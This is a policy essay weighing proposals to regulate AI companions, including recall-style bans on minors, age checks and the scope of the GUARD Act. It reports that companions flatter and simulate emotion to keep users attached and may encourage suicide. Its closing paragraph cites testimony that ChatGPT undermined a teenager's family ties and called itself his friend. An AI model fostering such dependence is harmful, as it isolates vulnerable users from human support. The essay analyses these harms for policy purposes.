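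Bernstein proposes treating AI companions as a public health problem and regulating them like medicines. The proposal is based on three layers of harm: companions lack guardrails against behavior such as encouraging suicide, their designers use flattery and simulated emotion to keep people attached, and companions may disrupt social skills. Most laws address the first layer and some the second. Excluding minors addresses all three for them, because it keeps them from using the product at all.

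Under the full scheme, a company would have to show before launch that its companion operates within guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use, and doesn't displace human relationships. An agency could also recall companions already on sale. American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein would have them look at its actual effect on health instead.

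Bernstein argues that laws barring minors from AI companions already work like recalls. They remove an unsafe product from one part of the market until its maker redesigns it, and don't affect customer service bots or travel planners. Carmakers now do some recalls by software update, and a companion company could do the same. Recalls needn't be permanent. Similarly, more than a third of new drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

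The comparison is useful because it puts the burden of proof on the seller. Parents can't run trials, while companies already collect data on how long people talk and when they return. A uniform standard also protects careful companies, which would otherwise lose customers to more manipulative rivals. Adults have grieved when companies changed their AI companions, so keeping a harmful design from children is kinder than withdrawing it once they are attached.

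But existing bills lack an approval procedure, which is what would make a recall temporary. Bernstein acknowledges that no agency has the authority to recall AI companions. Under the GUARD Act, a company could redesign its product so that it no longer simulates a relationship, and then offer it to minors. It would have no way to show that a companion that does simulate one is safe. For companions in the ordinary sense, the bill is therefore a ban rather than a recall.

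Such a procedure could also take years. Approval takes about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), an earlier version of the argument. A child who was 12 at the start of a seven-year review would be 19 at the end, and the model under test would be obsolete. Guardrails and excessive use could be tested in months. Displacement of friendships would be harder to test, because the randomised trials so far have lasted weeks and the harm Bernstein fears would develop over an adolescence. A workable agency would probably have to approve products provisionally and keep monitoring them, which Bernstein's plan for surveillance after launch would allow.

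### Teenagers will use them anyway

Supporters of harm reduction can reply that teenagers will lie about their age or find another site, so the law should make the products they use safer. Character.AI's former users provide some support for this. A ban could increase total harm if enough teenagers moved to much worse products.

Bernstein answers that regulation only has to make exclusion the default and penalise companies that don't check ages, even if some teenagers still get through. Governments could require Apple and Google to remove companions that break the rules from their American app stores, and could put pressure on payment companies, as the US did with online gambling. These measures would hurt large companies, which need the American market, but would do less against a small, free site that runs in a browser.

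Some teenagers will get around an age limit, but it may still work. Its effect depends on how many teenagers use companions only because a popular app makes it easy, and nobody has measured this. An age limit also mostly affects children who have not yet formed an attachment, so it is closer to drug prevention than to needle exchange. Companion policy could combine prevention with harm reduction, as drug policy does. Teenagers who are already attached need a gradual ending, for which Character.AI allowed a few weeks, and somewhere else to turn.

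Age checks also burden adults. The GUARD Act would require everyone who uses an AI companion to create an account and verify their age. The widower would have to prove that he is over 18 before he could talk about his wife. Some users who hide their companions would give them up, or look for a site without age checks, rather than link their identity to one.

JCOTS proposes a milder system. Intimate features, such as romantic conversation and simulated empathy, would be off by default for everyone, and adults could turn them on through an account. Minors' accounts would block these features, but parents could loosen the controls. Bernstein objects that children routinely get round parental controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. That is a strong objection to relying on parents alone, but the same children would get round an age check. More importantly, if the JCOTS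 system worked as intended, a parent could let an isolated 16-year-old keep a companion, which the GUARD Act would forbid.

### Companion apps and general assistants

Most of these rules were written for companion apps, although most people who seek company from AI use a general-purpose assistant. Shi and colleagues cite company reports that about 3% of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. They consider SB 243's definition of a companion reasonably broad but want it to clearly cover general-purpose assistants. JCOTS warns that the exemptions in laws like SB 243 may exclude mainstream chatbots.

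If a law defines AI companions by how they are marketed, companies can avoid it by selling the same product as an assistant. Defining them by what they can do would cover almost any modern assistant, because almost any can act as a friend. Barring minors from all of these would also take away their help with subjects like algebra. The GUARD Act tries to avoid this by defining "AI chatbots" and "AI companions" separately and barring minors only from companions. Its effect would depend largely on whether a regulator classified ChatGPT as a companion.

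JCOTS concludes that the distinction makes no sense for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and its design. It would instead regulate features, and exempt products that limit long or continuing conversations or that a risk assessment has shown to be safe. Children could still use a homework helper that keeps no memory between sessions, but an assistant that remembered a pupil's troubles and asked about them the next day would have to meet the stricter rules.

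Shi and colleagues would also regulate how a person's use changes over months. Companies would warn new users that AI support may change whom they prefer to confide in, and notify them when a conversation turns from a task to their feelings. They would also limit what the AI remembers from earlier emotional conversations, and publish independent audits of whether heavy use is associated with less human contact. The audits are the best of these proposals, because companies hold data that outside researchers lack. The case for limiting memory is weaker, since memory made no difference to people's psychosocial health in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The notification could even hurt users, because it would arrive just as they had begun to say what was wrong and might feel like a rebuke.

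Covering general assistants matters most for the teenagers a ban is meant to protect. The 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI had been talking to ChatGPT, not a companion app. According to his family's Senate testimony, ChatGPT told the boy that his brother had met only the version of him that he let his brother see, and called itself "still your friend".
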